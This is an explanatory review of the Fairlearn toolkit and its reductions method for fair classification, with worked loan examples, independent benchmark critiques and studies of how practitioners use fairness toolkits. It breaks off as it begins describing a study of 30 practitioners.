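# Critiques and evaluations of Fairlearn and its reductions approach to fair classification

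## What is Fairlearn, and how does its reductions method work?

Fairlearn is an open-source Python library for measuring how differently a machine-learning model treats groups of people, and for training or adjusting models to reduce those differences. Packages that offer fairness metrics, and usually algorithms for reducing disparities, are called fairness toolkits. Researchers often study Fairlearn alongside AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), IBM's open-source toolkit.

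Suppose a bank uses a binary classifier, a model that sorts cases into two classes, to predict which applicants will repay a loan, and lends to those it predicts will repay. The bank's data scientist gives Fairlearn the model's predictions, the true outcomes and a sensitive feature, the library's term for an attribute, such as sex or age, that defines the groups to compare. Fairlearn then calculates the model's error rates and selection rates for each group. This is the group fairness approach, which judges a model by comparing its behaviour across groups rather than individuals.

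### From a paper to a library

Fairlearn began as the companion code to *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer, Dudík, Langford and Wallach, 2018), which showed how to turn fair classification into a series of ordinary training problems. Dudík and Wallach worked at Microsoft Research in New York, and Microsoft opened the software project in May 2018. The Python package repository piwheels lists Fairlearn releases from version 0.2.0 in June 2018 to version 0.14.0 in June 2026.

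Dudík, by then the project's technical lead, described what happened in between in Microsoft's *Fairlearn* (2020), a white paper he wrote with Sarah Bird, Wallach and Kathleen Walker. Some of the 2018 authors had tried to bring the method into industry. They found that practitioners usually had more basic fairness problems to deal with before any algorithm could help, and that reducing unfairness in binary classifiers was "a relatively rare use case". Practitioners more commonly needed a way to assess a model, so the package, which had started as one mitigation algorithm, gained a second part for measurement.

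*Fairlearn* (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023) is the standard academic description of the library. Its six authors were the library's maintainers at the time, and the project had by then moved from Microsoft to independent governance.

### Two criteria for equal treatment

Most of what follows depends on two definitions. In these definitions, X is the information the model uses about a person, A is the sensitive feature, Y is the true outcome (1 or 0), and h(X) is the model's prediction (also 1 or 0).

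Demographic parity is the condition that every group receives positive predictions at the same rate:

E[h(X) | A = a] = E[h(X)] for every group a.

Since h(X) is either 1 or 0, its average over a group is simply the share of that group that the model selects.

Equalized odds is the condition that every group has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. The true positive rate is the share of people with a positive outcome whom the model selects (applicants who would repay and get the loan). The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative outcome whom it selects anyway. In symbols:

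E[h(X) | A = a, Y = y] = E[h(X) | Y = y] for every group a, and for y = 0 and y = 1.

If a model selects 60 of 100 older loan applicants and 30 of 100 younger ones, the selection rates are 0.60 and 0.30. Fairlearn's demographic parity difference is the highest rate minus the lowest, here 0.30. Its demographic parity ratio is the lowest rate divided by the highest, here 0.5. Perfect parity would give a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1.

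Equalized odds also depends on who would have repaid. Suppose 50 of the older applicants and 40 of the younger would have. The model selects all 50 older applicants who would repay, plus 10 who would default. Among the younger, it selects 30 of the 40 who would repay and no defaulters. That makes 20 mistakes in 200 cases, an error rate of 10%. The true positive rates are 1.00 for the older group and 0.75 for the younger, a gap of 0.25. The false positive rates are 0.20 and 0, a gap of 0.20. Fairlearn reports the larger gap, 0.25, according to its *Common fairness metrics* guide.

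The two criteria can give different results for the same model. Agarwal and colleagues repeated two known objections to demographic parity. First, a model can satisfy it by selecting people carefully in one group and at random in another, as long as the selection rates match. Second, if the groups' outcome rates differ, even a perfect model violates it. In the loan example, perfect predictions would select 50 and 40 people, giving a demographic parity difference of 0.10 but an equalized odds difference of zero. Equalized odds, however, treats the recorded outcomes as correct, which is a strong assumption if past discrimination helped produce them.

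### What the library contains

The main tool for assessment is a class called MetricFrame, which computes the user's chosen metrics for the whole data set and for each group, along with the differences and ratios between groups. Fairlearn's *Performing a Fairness Assessment* tutorial works through an example with 18 people in three groups. The selection rates are 0.75, 0.50 and 0.50, so the parity difference is a moderate 0.25. The false positive rates are 1.00, 0 and 0.67, so the equalized odds difference is 1.0, the worst possible score. But that score depends on only three people with negative outcomes, two in one group who were both selected and one in another group who was not. The tutorial shows group counts next to the metrics so that users can spot this sort of noise.

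Fairlearn has several mitigation algorithms, which act at different stages. CorrelationRemover applies a linear transformation to the data before training to remove the other columns' correlation with the sensitive feature. ThresholdOptimizer is a postprocessing method that leaves the trained model unchanged and sets a separate score threshold for each group. It can meet a parity criterion exactly on the data used to set the thresholds, often with some loss of accuracy, but it requires each person's group membership at the time of decision. Microsoft warned that this information may be unavailable then, or that the law may forbid its use.

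ExponentiatedGradient and GridSearch act during training and implement the reductions approach of the 2018 paper. The library also has an adversarial method, which trains one neural network to predict while training a second to recover the sensitive feature from the predictions. IBM's toolkit, AIF360, also offers exponentiated gradient, but its *demo exponentiated gradient reduction* notebook shows that AIF360 wraps Fairlearn's code, so testing the algorithm in either toolkit largely tests the same software.

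### The reduction, step by step

Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest error, err(h) = P[h(X) ≠ Y]. The reductions approach adds constraints:

minimise err(Q) subject to Mμ(Q) ≤ c.

Q is a randomized classifier, a set of models with a probability attached to each. It makes each prediction with one model drawn at random according to those probabilities. The vector μ(Q) lists the averages used in the fairness criterion. For demographic parity, these are each group's selection rate and the overall selection rate. The matrix M subtracts the overall rate from each group's rate, and c is the amount of violation the user will tolerate.

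With two groups, this gives four inequalities. The older applicants' rate may be at most c above the overall rate and at most c below it, and the same limits apply to the younger applicants' rate. In the example, the overall rate is 0.45, and each group's rate is 0.15 away from it. If c is 0.01, the model violates two of the four inequalities, because the older applicants' rate is too high and the younger applicants' rate is too low.

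The user's bound limits each group's distance from the overall rate, so the maintainers caution in Fairlearn's *Mitigation* guide that the gap between two groups can be up to twice the bound. With a bound of 0.01, the demographic parity difference may be 0.02 even when the software is working correctly.

The next step is a standard one in constrained optimisation. It folds the constraints into the quantity to minimise, by charging for violations:

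L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + λᵀ(Mμ(Q) − c).

This expression is the Lagrangian. Each entry of λ is the weight on violations of one constraint. The weights cannot be negative, and their sum cannot exceed a cap, B. In practice, the algorithm computes the error and the averages from the training data and loosens the constraints slightly to allow for sampling noise.

Agarwal and colleagues then treated the problem as a zero-sum game in which the learner chooses Q to minimize L and the other player chooses the Lagrange multipliers to maximize it. At equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its choice, and Q is the most accurate randomized classifier that satisfies the constraints, up to an error controlled by the cap B and the stopping tolerance.

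The game proceeds in rounds, and all penalties start out equal. For demographic parity, the equal penalties on "too high" and "too low" cancel, so the first round trains only for accuracy. The player that sets the penalties then checks the resulting model against each constraint and adds the violation, multiplied by a step size, to a running score for that constraint. Penalties are proportional to the exponential of these scores, hence the name exponentiated gradient. In the loan example, with c at 0.01, the scores for "older too high" and "younger too low" each rise by 0.14 times the step size, while the other two each fall by 0.16 times the step size.

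The learner's reply is where the word "reduction" comes from. Once the prices are fixed, finding the best model is an ordinary weighted classification problem. Each person carries a cost C⁰ for a negative prediction and a cost C¹ for a positive one. Under demographic parity:

C⁰ = 1 if Y = 1, and 0 otherwise;

C¹ = (1 if Y = 0, and 0 otherwise) + λ_A / p_A − Σ λ_a.

Here p_A is the share of the data that belongs to the person's group, λ_A is that group's "too high" price minus its "too low" price, and the sum runs over all groups. Suppose the second round's prices give λ = 0.1 for older applicants and −0.1 for younger ones. Each group makes up half the data, so selecting an older applicant now costs an extra 0.2, and selecting a younger one costs 0.2 less. The algorithm labels each person with the cheaper prediction and uses the difference between the two costs as the person's weight:

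| Applicant | Cost of rejecting | Cost of selecting | Training label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, would repay | 1 | 0.2 | select | 0.8 |
| Older, would default | 0 | 1.2 | reject | 1.2 |
| Younger, would repay | 1 | −0.2 | select | 1.2 |
| Younger, would default | 0 | 0.8 | reject | 0.8 |

Training with these weights penalizes a model more for rejecting younger applicants who would repay, and less for rejecting older ones who would. If the multipliers rise to 0.6 and −0.6, the added penalty for accepting an older applicant reaches 1.2, which exceeds the penalty for a mistake. An older applicant who would repay is then labeled "reject" in the next training run, with a weight of 0.2. So the method changes labels as well as weights, though the white paper's plain-language account mentions only the weights.

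After each round, the algorithm averages all the models and penalty weights so far, and it stops once neither player could improve on its average by more than a tolerance ν. For demographic parity, the proof guarantees that it stops within 16B² log(2k + 1) / ν² rounds, where k is the number of groups. This bound is very loose. With two groups, B = 10 and ν = 0.01, it allows about 26 million training runs, while Microsoft put the usual number at 10 to 20.

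### What the randomized result looks like

The output is a mixture of models, and both its error and its selection rates are weighted averages of theirs. Take the loan model from before, which selects 60 and 30 people with 10% error, and mix it half and half with a model that selects 45 from each group with 16% error. The expected selection rate is 0.525 for older applicants and 0.375 for younger ones. The parity difference is 0.15, and the error is 13%. (The parity ratio does not average in this way. It comes to about 0.71, where the midpoint of 0.5 and 1 would be 0.75.)

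Drawing the first model a third of the time instead lowers the difference to 0.10, with an error of 14%. Randomizing can therefore reach trade-offs that no single model in the family offers. By tightening or loosening c, a user can trace an approximate Pareto frontier, the set of models for which no other model is both more accurate and less disparate.

If the first model would select an applicant and the second would reject them, the loan decision is made at random, and the applicant might get a different answer by applying again with identical papers. The maintainers tell users about this in Fairlearn's *Mitigations* guide, and the library gives access to the probabilities used in the draw.

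GridSearch avoids randomized predictions by producing a single model. It trains one model for each set of penalty weights in a grid and lets the user keep the one with the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness. "A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification" (2018) acknowledges that this could lower accuracy or modestly violate the constraints.

### What the authors claimed, and what they conceded

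Agarwal and colleagues claimed that their method would work with any base learner (an ordinary training algorithm), because the learner takes only features, labels and weights as input and doesn't depend on the fairness criterion. They also claimed that it would cover every criterion expressible as linear inequalities on certain averages, including equal true positive rates and equal accuracy across groups, and that users could choose the tradeoff between accuracy and parity. The finished model would not need the sensitive feature at prediction time, which is the main practical advantage over setting thresholds by group. In their own experiments, the method generally matched or beat the older methods they compared it with.

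"Any base learner" needs some qualification. Fairlearn requires the learner to accept sample weights. The proof also assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum of the weighted error. The logistic regression and boosted trees in the paper's experiments minimise a smoother substitute, so the theory does not strictly cover those runs.

The guarantee for new data also depends on the size of each group. For most families of models, the bound on the fairness violation shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so it is about ten times looser for a group with a hundredth as many members. The guarantee is therefore weakest for small minorities, who are often the reason for running a fairness check.

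*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* acknowledges that grid search becomes impractical as the number of groups grows. With two groups under demographic parity, the search takes little compute because the penalty added for one group determines the reduction for the other, leaving only one number to vary. With four groups, the search has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds. At ten values per dimension, that would mean a thousand training runs for demographic parity and a million for equalized odds. The paper calls both cases "prohibitively costly". Exponentiated gradient handles additional groups much better, since its bound on the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of constraints.

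The method also cannot enforce calibration, which requires a given score to correspond to the same chance of a positive outcome in every group, or the closely related predictive parity, which requires the people a model selects to have positive outcomes at the same rate in each group. Each constraint must average over a set of people that stays the same whichever model is used. The set of people selected changes with the model, so the average for a mix of models is no longer the proportional mix of their averages, and the constraint is no longer linear. A bank therefore cannot use the reductions method to require that approved borrowers repay equally often across groups.

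A user may impose several fairness criteria at once, but if they contradict each other, the algorithm's guarantees become meaningless. "A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification" leaves open how to choose among competing criteria and how to train without the sensitive feature. The algorithm can make predictions without that feature, but it needs it during training to compute the fairness penalties.

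## Do the reductions algorithms hold up when others test them?

Agarwal and colleagues, who invented exponentiated gradient, were the first to test it. They used four prediction tasks: who earns more than $50,000 a year (48,842 people), who reoffends (7,918 criminal defendants), who passes the bar exam (20,649 law students) and who holds a prestigious job (60,420 people from a Dutch census). The sensitive feature was sex or race, and one version of the income task combined the two into four groups.

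The researchers compared the reductions approach with three older methods. Reweighting changes how much each training example counts, so that group and outcome are no longer correlated in the data. Relabeling flips the training labels of borderline cases until the disparity disappears. Postprocessing sets a separate decision threshold for each group. Because it needs each person's group at prediction time, the researchers gave every method that information.

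Exponentiated gradient generally matched or beat relabeling, reweighting and postprocessing, within statistical error. Relabeling often fell short of the Pareto frontier. Reweighting reached the frontier but often left a large disparity. Postprocessing removed nearly all of the disparity, but sometimes made more mistakes than exponentiated gradient did at a similar disparity. In these tests, nearly every method cut the disparity substantially with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch census.

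The comparison with postprocessing was uneven. Agarwal and colleagues ran exponentiated gradient at many tolerances, from 0.001 to 0.1, but ran postprocessing only at exact parity. Their results therefore don't show which method is more accurate for a user who would accept a gap of 0.05.

### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. Hardt had co-written the 2016 paper that introduced the postprocessing method, so both sides in this dispute have tested their own work. However, Cruz and Hardt published their code and the results for every model.

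They argued that two errors had distorted earlier comparisons. Researchers had held postprocessing to exact parity while letting other methods keep some disparity, and had compared methods that started from different underlying models. If a new method uses a better learner than the postprocessed baseline does, it may perform better because of the learner.

To fix the tolerance problem, Cruz and Hardt worked out how to choose group thresholds under a relaxed form of equalized odds:

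P[h(X) = 1 | A = a, Y = y] − P[h(X) = 1 | A = b, Y = y] ≤ r for every pair of groups a and b, and for y = 0 and y = 1.

For each group, the possible thresholds trace a curve of false positive and true positive rates, and choosing randomly between two thresholds can reach any point on the line between them. The total error is a weighted sum of the groups' rates, and r limits how far apart the groups' points may be, with 0 giving exact equalized odds. The problem is therefore a linear program, which standard software usually solves in a few seconds.

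Unprocessing deals with the other error. It takes a model trained to be fair and resets its group thresholds for accuracy alone, which amounts to removing the limit r. Suppose an ordinary model is 82% accurate with an equalized odds gap of 0.30, and a fairness-trained model is 80% accurate with a gap of 0.05. Neither is better on both counts. If the fairness-trained model reaches only 81% after unprocessing, its scores are less informative than the ordinary model's. Cruz and Hardt hypothesized that, in that case, postprocessing the ordinary model to a gap of 0.05 would leave it at least as accurate as the fairness-trained model.

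They tested this on five data sets from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey, each with between 600,000 and 2.3 million rows. The tasks were to predict income, employment, commuting time, public health coverage and changes of address. The groups were the four largest racial categories. A sixth data set, on medical spending, had about 49,000 rows.

Cruz and Hardt compared 20 algorithms. Four were ordinary learners with no fairness method: gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees), random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. The other 16 paired a learner with a fairness method. Exponentiated gradient, grid search and CorrelationRemover came from Fairlearn. A method that learns a new representation of the data came from AIF360. The last was FairGBM, a form of gradient boosting with built-in fairness constraints. Cruz and Hardt trained each algorithm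 50 times with different settings, making 1,000 models per data set. They repeated the census experiments with only the two largest groups, which brought the total to 11,000 models.

On each data set, they unprocessed all 1,000 models, picked the most accurate one regardless of fairness, and postprocessed it at tolerances spaced 0.01 apart. They made these choices on validation data and compared the results on separate test data.

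### What the 11,000 models showed

Among the methods that act before or during training, exponentiated gradient and FairGBM did best, each leading on some data sets. The two methods that alter the data before training gave poor trade-offs. The results of this harder test mostly support the 2018 claim that exponentiated gradient compares well with older alternatives.

Exponentiated gradient was slow to train, however. On the income and health coverage data, it took about ten times as long to fit as the gradient boosting model it wraps. Across the data sets, it and grid search took 10 to 100 times as long, as expected from methods that train the same learner repeatedly. FairGBM added relatively little time, so users of gradient boosting have a much faster method that also acts during training.

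Postprocessing the single most accurate model matched or beat all 1,000 models on every data set and at every level of disparity, within 95% confidence intervals. A user who can set group thresholds therefore has little reason to use exponentiated gradient, which takes ten times the computation. The result doesn't show that exponentiated gradient is always worse, since postprocessing sometimes only matched it.

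Cruz and Hardt advised taking the best unconstrained model and optimising its group thresholds. But on three of the five census data sets in their experiment, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a Fairlearn method: CorrelationRemover on commuting time and employment, and grid search on changes of address. They interpret this as the fairness methods producing better scores there, possibly because some of them use far more computing power. A user who trained only unconstrained models, as they advised, would have missed the most accurate model on those three data sets.

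In theory, thresholds should do well when a model's scores are close to the true probability of the outcome given everything known about a person, because postprocessing those scores is then close to optimal among all classifiers that satisfy equalized odds. Gradient boosting on a million rows of census data may produce such scores. Other researchers have constructed cases where postprocessing falls short, but Cruz and Hardt found none among the 11,000 models. The confidence intervals were wide on the smaller medical data set, and Cruz and Hardt accept that scores from small data sets may be further from the true probabilities.

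The two-group experiments provide less evidence than their number suggests, because there was little disparity for the methods to reduce. When the data included only Black and white respondents, the most accurate model already had an equalized odds gap below 0.1 on four of the five census data sets, and below 0.01 on two.

### When group thresholds are not an option

All these results concern equalized odds on tabular data. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, and they took no position on whether equalizing error rates is the right goal.

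The more important limit is that the winning method sets group thresholds, so a lender that can't ask applicants their race, or can't lawfully use the answer, can't use it. Such a lender has to choose among the remaining methods, of which exponentiated gradient was one of the two best. But that ranking is only a rough guide for the lender, because the census data includes race, and a model without access to it might do worse.

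Fairlearn's threshold tool, ThresholdOptimizer, has also lagged behind the research. Cruz and Hardt wrote that popular packages lacked approximate parity for thresholds, and released their own package, error-parity. Its documentation, socialfoundations' *Constraints*, lists a tolerance setting for every criterion, including equalized odds. According to its *v0.13.0* release notes, Fairlearn added relaxed constraints to ThresholdOptimizer for all criteria "except equalized_odds". piwheels dates that release to October 2025, about two years after Cruz and Hardt's paper.

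Fairlearn users can now ask for group thresholds that approximately satisfy criteria such as demographic parity, but they still cannot do so for equalized odds, the criterion that Cruz and Hardt studied. Fairlearn's *WIP* (work in progress) pull request, a proposed code change, would add that option, but it was still an open draft in November 2025. The draft release notes for Fairlearn's *v0.14.0*, which followed in June 2026, do not list this change.

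Fairlearn's threshold and reductions methods define their tolerances differently. According to Fairlearn's reference pages, the new tolerance setting for thresholds limits the gap between the highest and lowest group rates. The reductions bound limits how far each group's rate can be from the overall rate, so a threshold tolerance of 0.02 can correspond to a reductions bound of 0.01.

Fairlearn's developers have also worked on running time. According to the project's release notes, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of fairlearn*, version 0.9.0 in 2023 brought "substantial speed-ups" to exponentiated gradient for simple learners such as logistic regression. The change sped up the bookkeeping between training runs, so it is unlikely to help much with gradient boosting on a million rows, where the repeated training itself takes most of the time.

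Delaney and colleagues (2024) raised a different complaint in *OxonFair*, which presents a rival toolkit. They wrote that Fairlearn's threshold tool does not support validation data, so users may tune thresholds on the same data that trained the model. A model usually performs better on its training data than on new cases, and thresholds that equalise the groups there may not equalise them elsewhere. AIF360 guards against this with cross-validation, but handles only two groups. The complaint accurately describes Fairlearn's default behaviour, but the release notes describe an option for passing in an already trained model, which lets users fit the thresholds on held-out data.

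### Decisions by lottery

Exponentiated gradient produces a randomized classifier, so a bank using it would decide loans partly by chance. Many people would object to that, and it would be hard to give a reason to an applicant who was rejected because of a random draw.

In the earlier loan example, one model selects 60 older and 30 younger applicants and the other selects 45 of each, so they must disagree about at least 15 people in each group. If the bank mixes the models half and half, a coin toss decides the outcome for at least 30 of the 200 applicants. The mixture's error rate and parity difference don't measure how many decisions are left to chance.

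A bank could instead take a majority vote among the models, giving each applicant one stable answer. But the vote's selection rates may differ from the mixture's average rates, so the fairness guarantee would no longer apply. Grid search avoids random choice among models, but in the 2018 experiments it sometimes failed to reach the lowest disparities on the training data. On the test data, it came very close to exponentiated gradient.

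The objection also applies to postprocessing. According to Fairlearn, matching groups exactly typically requires randomizing between two thresholds. Allowing a small disparity can make randomization unnecessary, as in Cruz and Hardt's example, where the best solution at a tolerance of 0.05 used none. Fairlearn's threshold tool still lacks a tolerance for equalized odds, so its users can't make that tradeoff. OxonFair's standard method uses one fixed threshold per group, and Delaney and colleagues concede that a method with randomized thresholds can outperform it.

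A related kind of arbitrariness affects models that don't randomize. Several models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about particular people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. An applicant's result then depends on which of these models the bank happened to train. In *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) showed that methods that optimise only group fairness and accuracy can make this worse even while the usual metrics look good. They proposed measuring arbitrariness as well, and offered a way to combine models that makes predictions more consistent. Their finding covers fairness interventions in general, so switching from exponentiated gradient to a deterministic method removes the randomization but may still leave an applicant's result dependent on which model was trained.

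### Fairness on new data

A fairness constraint applies to the training data, but most of the people a model will judge are not in that data. In *FIFA*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how much this matters for the reductions method. They used grid search to train ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, to tell whether people in celebrity photographs had blond hair, with gender as the sensitive feature. They also used exponentiated gradient to train logistic regression models on the US income and Dutch census data. In each case they compared the standard method with a version that included their own correction.

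| Task and model | Method | Equalized odds violation in training | On test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair, ResNet-18 | Grid search | 6.69% | 20.29% |
| Blond hair, ResNet-18 | Grid search with correction | 5.31% | 2.75% |
| US income, logistic regression | Exponentiated gradient | 6.79% | 6.75% |
| US income, logistic regression | Exponentiated gradient with correction | 7.89% | 2.78% |
| Dutch census, logistic regression | Exponentiated gradient | 3.79% | 4.43% |
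| Dutch census, logistic regression | Exponentiated gradient with correction | 3.72% | 4.35% |

These runs all used a tolerance of 0.01. The violation tripled for the image network and barely changed for logistic regression, so the problem seems to affect mainly large models. A large network can memorize nearly every training label. If it makes no mistakes on the training data, every group has the same error rates and equalized odds is already satisfied, so the constraint has nothing to correct. The mistakes appear on new data, and they may be more common in groups with few examples.

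The correction requires the model to separate rare combinations of group and outcome by a wider margin. It helped a lot on the photographs but hardly at all on the Dutch census. The gains in the table are probably somewhat inflated, because Deng and colleagues reported the settings that scored best on the test data, and their version had more settings to tune.

The grid search model had also missed its tolerance in training, so that row doesn't show a constraint that was met in training failing on test data. Deng and colleagues came closer to showing this in a separate experiment, where they trained a smaller network, ResNet-10, until it did well on both accuracy and equalized odds in training. The gap between its training and test results was more than ten times as large for equalized odds as for classification error.

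The image experiment left out exponentiated gradient because the algorithm has to keep all its intermediate models to make predictions, which is impractical when each model is a large network. Delaney and colleagues wrote in 2024 that neither Fairlearn nor AIF360 could handle images or text, according to the toolkits' documentation. Fairlearn 0.13.0 has since allowed exponentiated gradient and ThresholdOptimizer to accept data with more than two dimensions, the usual format for images. This change removes a technical barrier but doesn't address overfitting.

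### More than two outcomes

The original method handles only yes-or-no predictions. In *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026) extended Fairlearn's code to problems with more than two possible outcomes, such as low, medium and high admission scores. Their version of demographic parity requires every group to receive each outcome at the same rate. They also added a constraint that enforces demographic parity and equalized odds together.

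On seven data sets with three or more outcomes, they compared three versions of the new method with plain logistic regression. They scored predictions by F1, which balances false alarms against missed cases, and measured disparity in three ways. At least one version beat logistic regression on both F1 and disparity in 90.5% of the comparisons. Predictions got somewhat worse on the two data sets with the most outcomes.

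The results were weaker with random forests, where an older method that resamples the training data performed better. Boubekraoui and colleagues suggest that small changes in the fairness weights act like noise on a random forest, whereas gradient boosting can adjust to them smoothly. This further qualifies the 2018 claim that the reductions method works with any base learner, because how much it helps depends on the learner.

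Their tests on three data sets with yes-or-no outcomes are also an independent check on the original algorithm. With a demographic parity constraint, exponentiated gradient widened the gaps in error rates on the US income data. It was more dependable with an equalized odds constraint, reaching the Pareto frontier in eight of nine comparisons, compared with seven for the new combined constraint and six for demographic parity. Plain logistic regression was on the frontier in all nine because it predicted best, so reducing disparity did lower accuracy somewhat on these data sets.

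One result seems to contradict Cruz and Hardt. In tests by Boubekraoui and colleagues, a postprocessing method called Blackbox did worse than every version of the new algorithm, and had a worse overall trade-off than logistic regression with no fairness method. But these tests did not compare the methods at equal tolerances, which is one of the errors Cruz and Hardt set out to correct. The tests also used far smaller data sets, from 1,000 to about 31,000 rows, so the scores were probably further from the ideal that makes postprocessing work well.

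Some of the data is questionable too. Two of the three yes-or-no data sets were German Credit and COMPAS, the criminal records that Agarwal and colleagues had also used. Cruz and Hardt had deliberately left both out. Earlier researchers had found measurement bias in COMPAS and columns that reveal the outcome being predicted. German Credit has only 1,000 rows, dates from the 1970s, and encodes sex so that it can't be recovered accurately.

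Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) observed in *BiMi Sheets* that researchers often test new fairness methods against a small, established set of older ones, mostly from 2016 to 2019. Exponentiated gradient dates from that period. A new method that beats it may still do no better than group thresholds set at the same tolerance, which take seconds to compute once a good model exists.

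## What happens when practitioners try to use Fairlearn?

Researchers benchmarked the reductions algorithms using a finished data set, a known sensitive feature and a chosen fairness criterion, but practitioners often have none of these. Dudík and Wallach, who helped invent the reductions approach, also helped run an early study of what commercial teams needed, published a year before Fairlearn's 2020 white paper.

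For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 major companies. The teams worked on products such as chatbots, web search, translation, tutoring software and image captioning. The researchers then surveyed 267 practitioners to see how common the interviewees' problems were.

Most interviewees said their teams looked first to the training data when they wanted to make a product fairer, whereas fairness researchers had mostly treated the data as fixed and changed the model. In the survey, 21% of respondents said their team had tried to fix a fairness problem in a product, and 73% of those had collected more training data, the most common remedy.

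An engineer working on automated essay scoring said that, to score African American students fairly, the model had to be trained on high-scoring essays by African American students, but the team's data contained very few. The engineer wanted to know which schools to collect more from. Exponentiated gradient can give more weight to the few essays the team already has, but it can't supply new ones.

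Many teams also didn't know which group each user belonged to. Companies whose products serve US schools, for instance, usually can't collect pupils' race or gender. Of the respondents who were asked, 70% said that tools for checking fairness without individual demographic data would be very or extremely useful. One team working on automated hiring built a classifier to guess people's sex and ethnicity from their names and IP addresses, but decided not to use it. Fairlearn doesn't solve this problem, because its metrics require each person's group, and its reductions algorithms require it during training.

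Even teams with good demographic data may not know which groups to compare. A technical director told Holstein and colleagues that people usually start with ethnicity and gender, but that for automated essay scoring it might matter more whether the writer is a native speaker. Fairlearn compares only the groups the user defines, so it can't reveal disparities between other groups. Of the survey respondents, 51% said it was very or extremely accurate that their teams often discovered serious problems only after releasing a product.

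Selection rates and error rates suit decisions about who gets a loan or a job, but teams working on search engines or image captions also worried about products that repeat demeaning associations. These teams often could not find a suitable published metric for this harm.

The study supports Fairlearn's development in one respect, because it found that practitioners needed ways to measure fairness. Only 23% of the respondents asked about fairness metrics said that their team had any to track, and interviewees complained that they could not fix what they could not measure. Fairlearn became a library for computing metrics by group, which meets that need, at least for teams with suitable data.

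Holstein and colleagues recruited some interviewees by contacting teams whose products had been in the news for bias, and they acknowledge that these people may have been unusually motivated. Less motivated teams may never look for a metric. Only 21% of survey respondents said their team gave fairness a lot of priority or more, and 36% said it gave none.

Bird and colleagues made a similar point in the white paper a year later. They wrote that nobody can fully "debias" a system or guarantee its fairness, and that some unfairness comes from other parts of a product, such as a user interface that fails to account for some people's needs. However, Fairlearn's mitigation algorithms still worked only on the data, the model or its decisions.

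### Comparing the toolkits

In *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, Lee and Singh (2021) asked whether such toolkits were fit for commercial use. They compared six prominent toolkits and gathered practitioners' views through a focus group, interviews and an anonymous survey (Lee, 2021, talk abstract).

Lee and Singh ranked Fairlearn among the most useful and best documented toolkits, according to a later paper they co-wrote with Wesley Deng and others, *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022).

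Thirunahari's class slides, a second-hand summary of the paper, group the toolkits' shortcomings under features, fit to context and ease of use. The toolkits covered only part of the model-building process and offered little information about possible fixes. Practitioners had trouble adapting them to a particular case or fitting them into existing systems. The toolkits were hard to learn and gave limited guidance on choosing a metric, and their output could overwhelm users with information or oversimplify complex results. The slides also quote a warning that a badly designed toolkit could "engender false confidence in flawed algorithms". These complaints are about the six toolkits as a group, so it is unclear which apply to Fairlearn.

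In the doctoral thesis *Context-conscious fairness throughout the machine learning lifecycle* (2022), Lee describes many of the approaches in open-source toolkits as tackling "a narrowly defined technical challenge" and argues for choosing a mitigation strategy based on the source of the unfairness. This fits the essay-scoring case, where the problem was which schools had supplied the essays.

In *Towards Fairness in Practice*, Richardson and colleagues (2021) gave 20 practitioners a simulated scenario in which they had to make critical decisions with the help of fairness toolkits. The toolkits had a large influence on those decisions, but the participants' feedback showed much room for improvement in how the toolkits presented their results. This is a concern because people can be swayed by results they misunderstand. Richardson and colleagues used the feedback to write a rubric for judging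 toolkits.

### Watching people work

Wesley Deng and colleagues watched eleven industry practitioners use Fairlearn and AIF360 in think-aloud sessions, where participants describe what they are thinking as they work. The researchers then surveyed 56 practitioners to see how widely the findings applied.

Seven participants tried to make a model fair by dropping the sensitive feature from the data. This seldom works, because other columns usually contain much of the same information. Suppose a lender removes age from its loan model, and the model instead selects everyone with at least ten years of credit history. If 60 of 100 older applicants and 30 of 100 younger ones have that much history, the selection rates still differ, at 0.60 and 0.30.

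Leaving the sensitive feature out of the model is sometimes reasonable, and the law may require it. But a user who deletes the column from the dataset may believe they have removed the unfairness when they no longer have the data to check.

Participants made a different mistake with regression, where a model predicts a quantity instead of a class. Five of the seven who faced a regression problem turned it into a classification problem to suit the tools. This can hide a disparity or exaggerate one. Suppose a model sets a credit limit of $8,000 for every older customer and $5,500 for every younger one. If the analyst counts any limit above $5,000 as a positive outcome, both groups have a selection rate of 1.00 and the demographic parity difference is 0. If the analyst raises the cut-off to $6,000, the same model has a difference of 1.00, the worst possible score.

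Fairlearn doesn't require this choice, because MetricFrame can compute any suitable metric the user supplies. The average prediction in each group, for example, would show the $2,500 gap directly. The participants either didn't know this or found classification easier, and in both cases the toolkits' guidance was more at fault than the software's capabilities.

Most participants copied code from the toolkits' examples. This is ordinary programming practice, but each example already includes a choice of metric, groups and tolerance. Someone who copies code that checks demographic parity will use that metric whether or not it suits their problem.

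The participants also liked some things about Fairlearn, such as its similarity to scikit-learn, the standard Python library for machine learning. In both libraries, users train a model with one command and get predictions with another, so people who know scikit-learn can start quickly. But this similarity may also make it easier to run a mitigation algorithm before working out what it should achieve.

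Eleven sessions are too few to establish how common any of these mistakes are, but they do show that working practitioners make them. Practitioners dropped the sensitive feature in seven of the sessions, which suggests that this mistake is not rare. Wesley Deng and colleagues also had some ties to Fairlearn, since Holstein co-wrote the paper and they thanked Dudík for feedback on it.

### A box to tick

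In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) studied 30 practitioners to see whether toolkits prompt people to think harder about fairness or let them stop thinking about it sooner. Eleven had used Fairlearn before, nine had used AIF360, and ten had no practical experience of algorithmic fairness.

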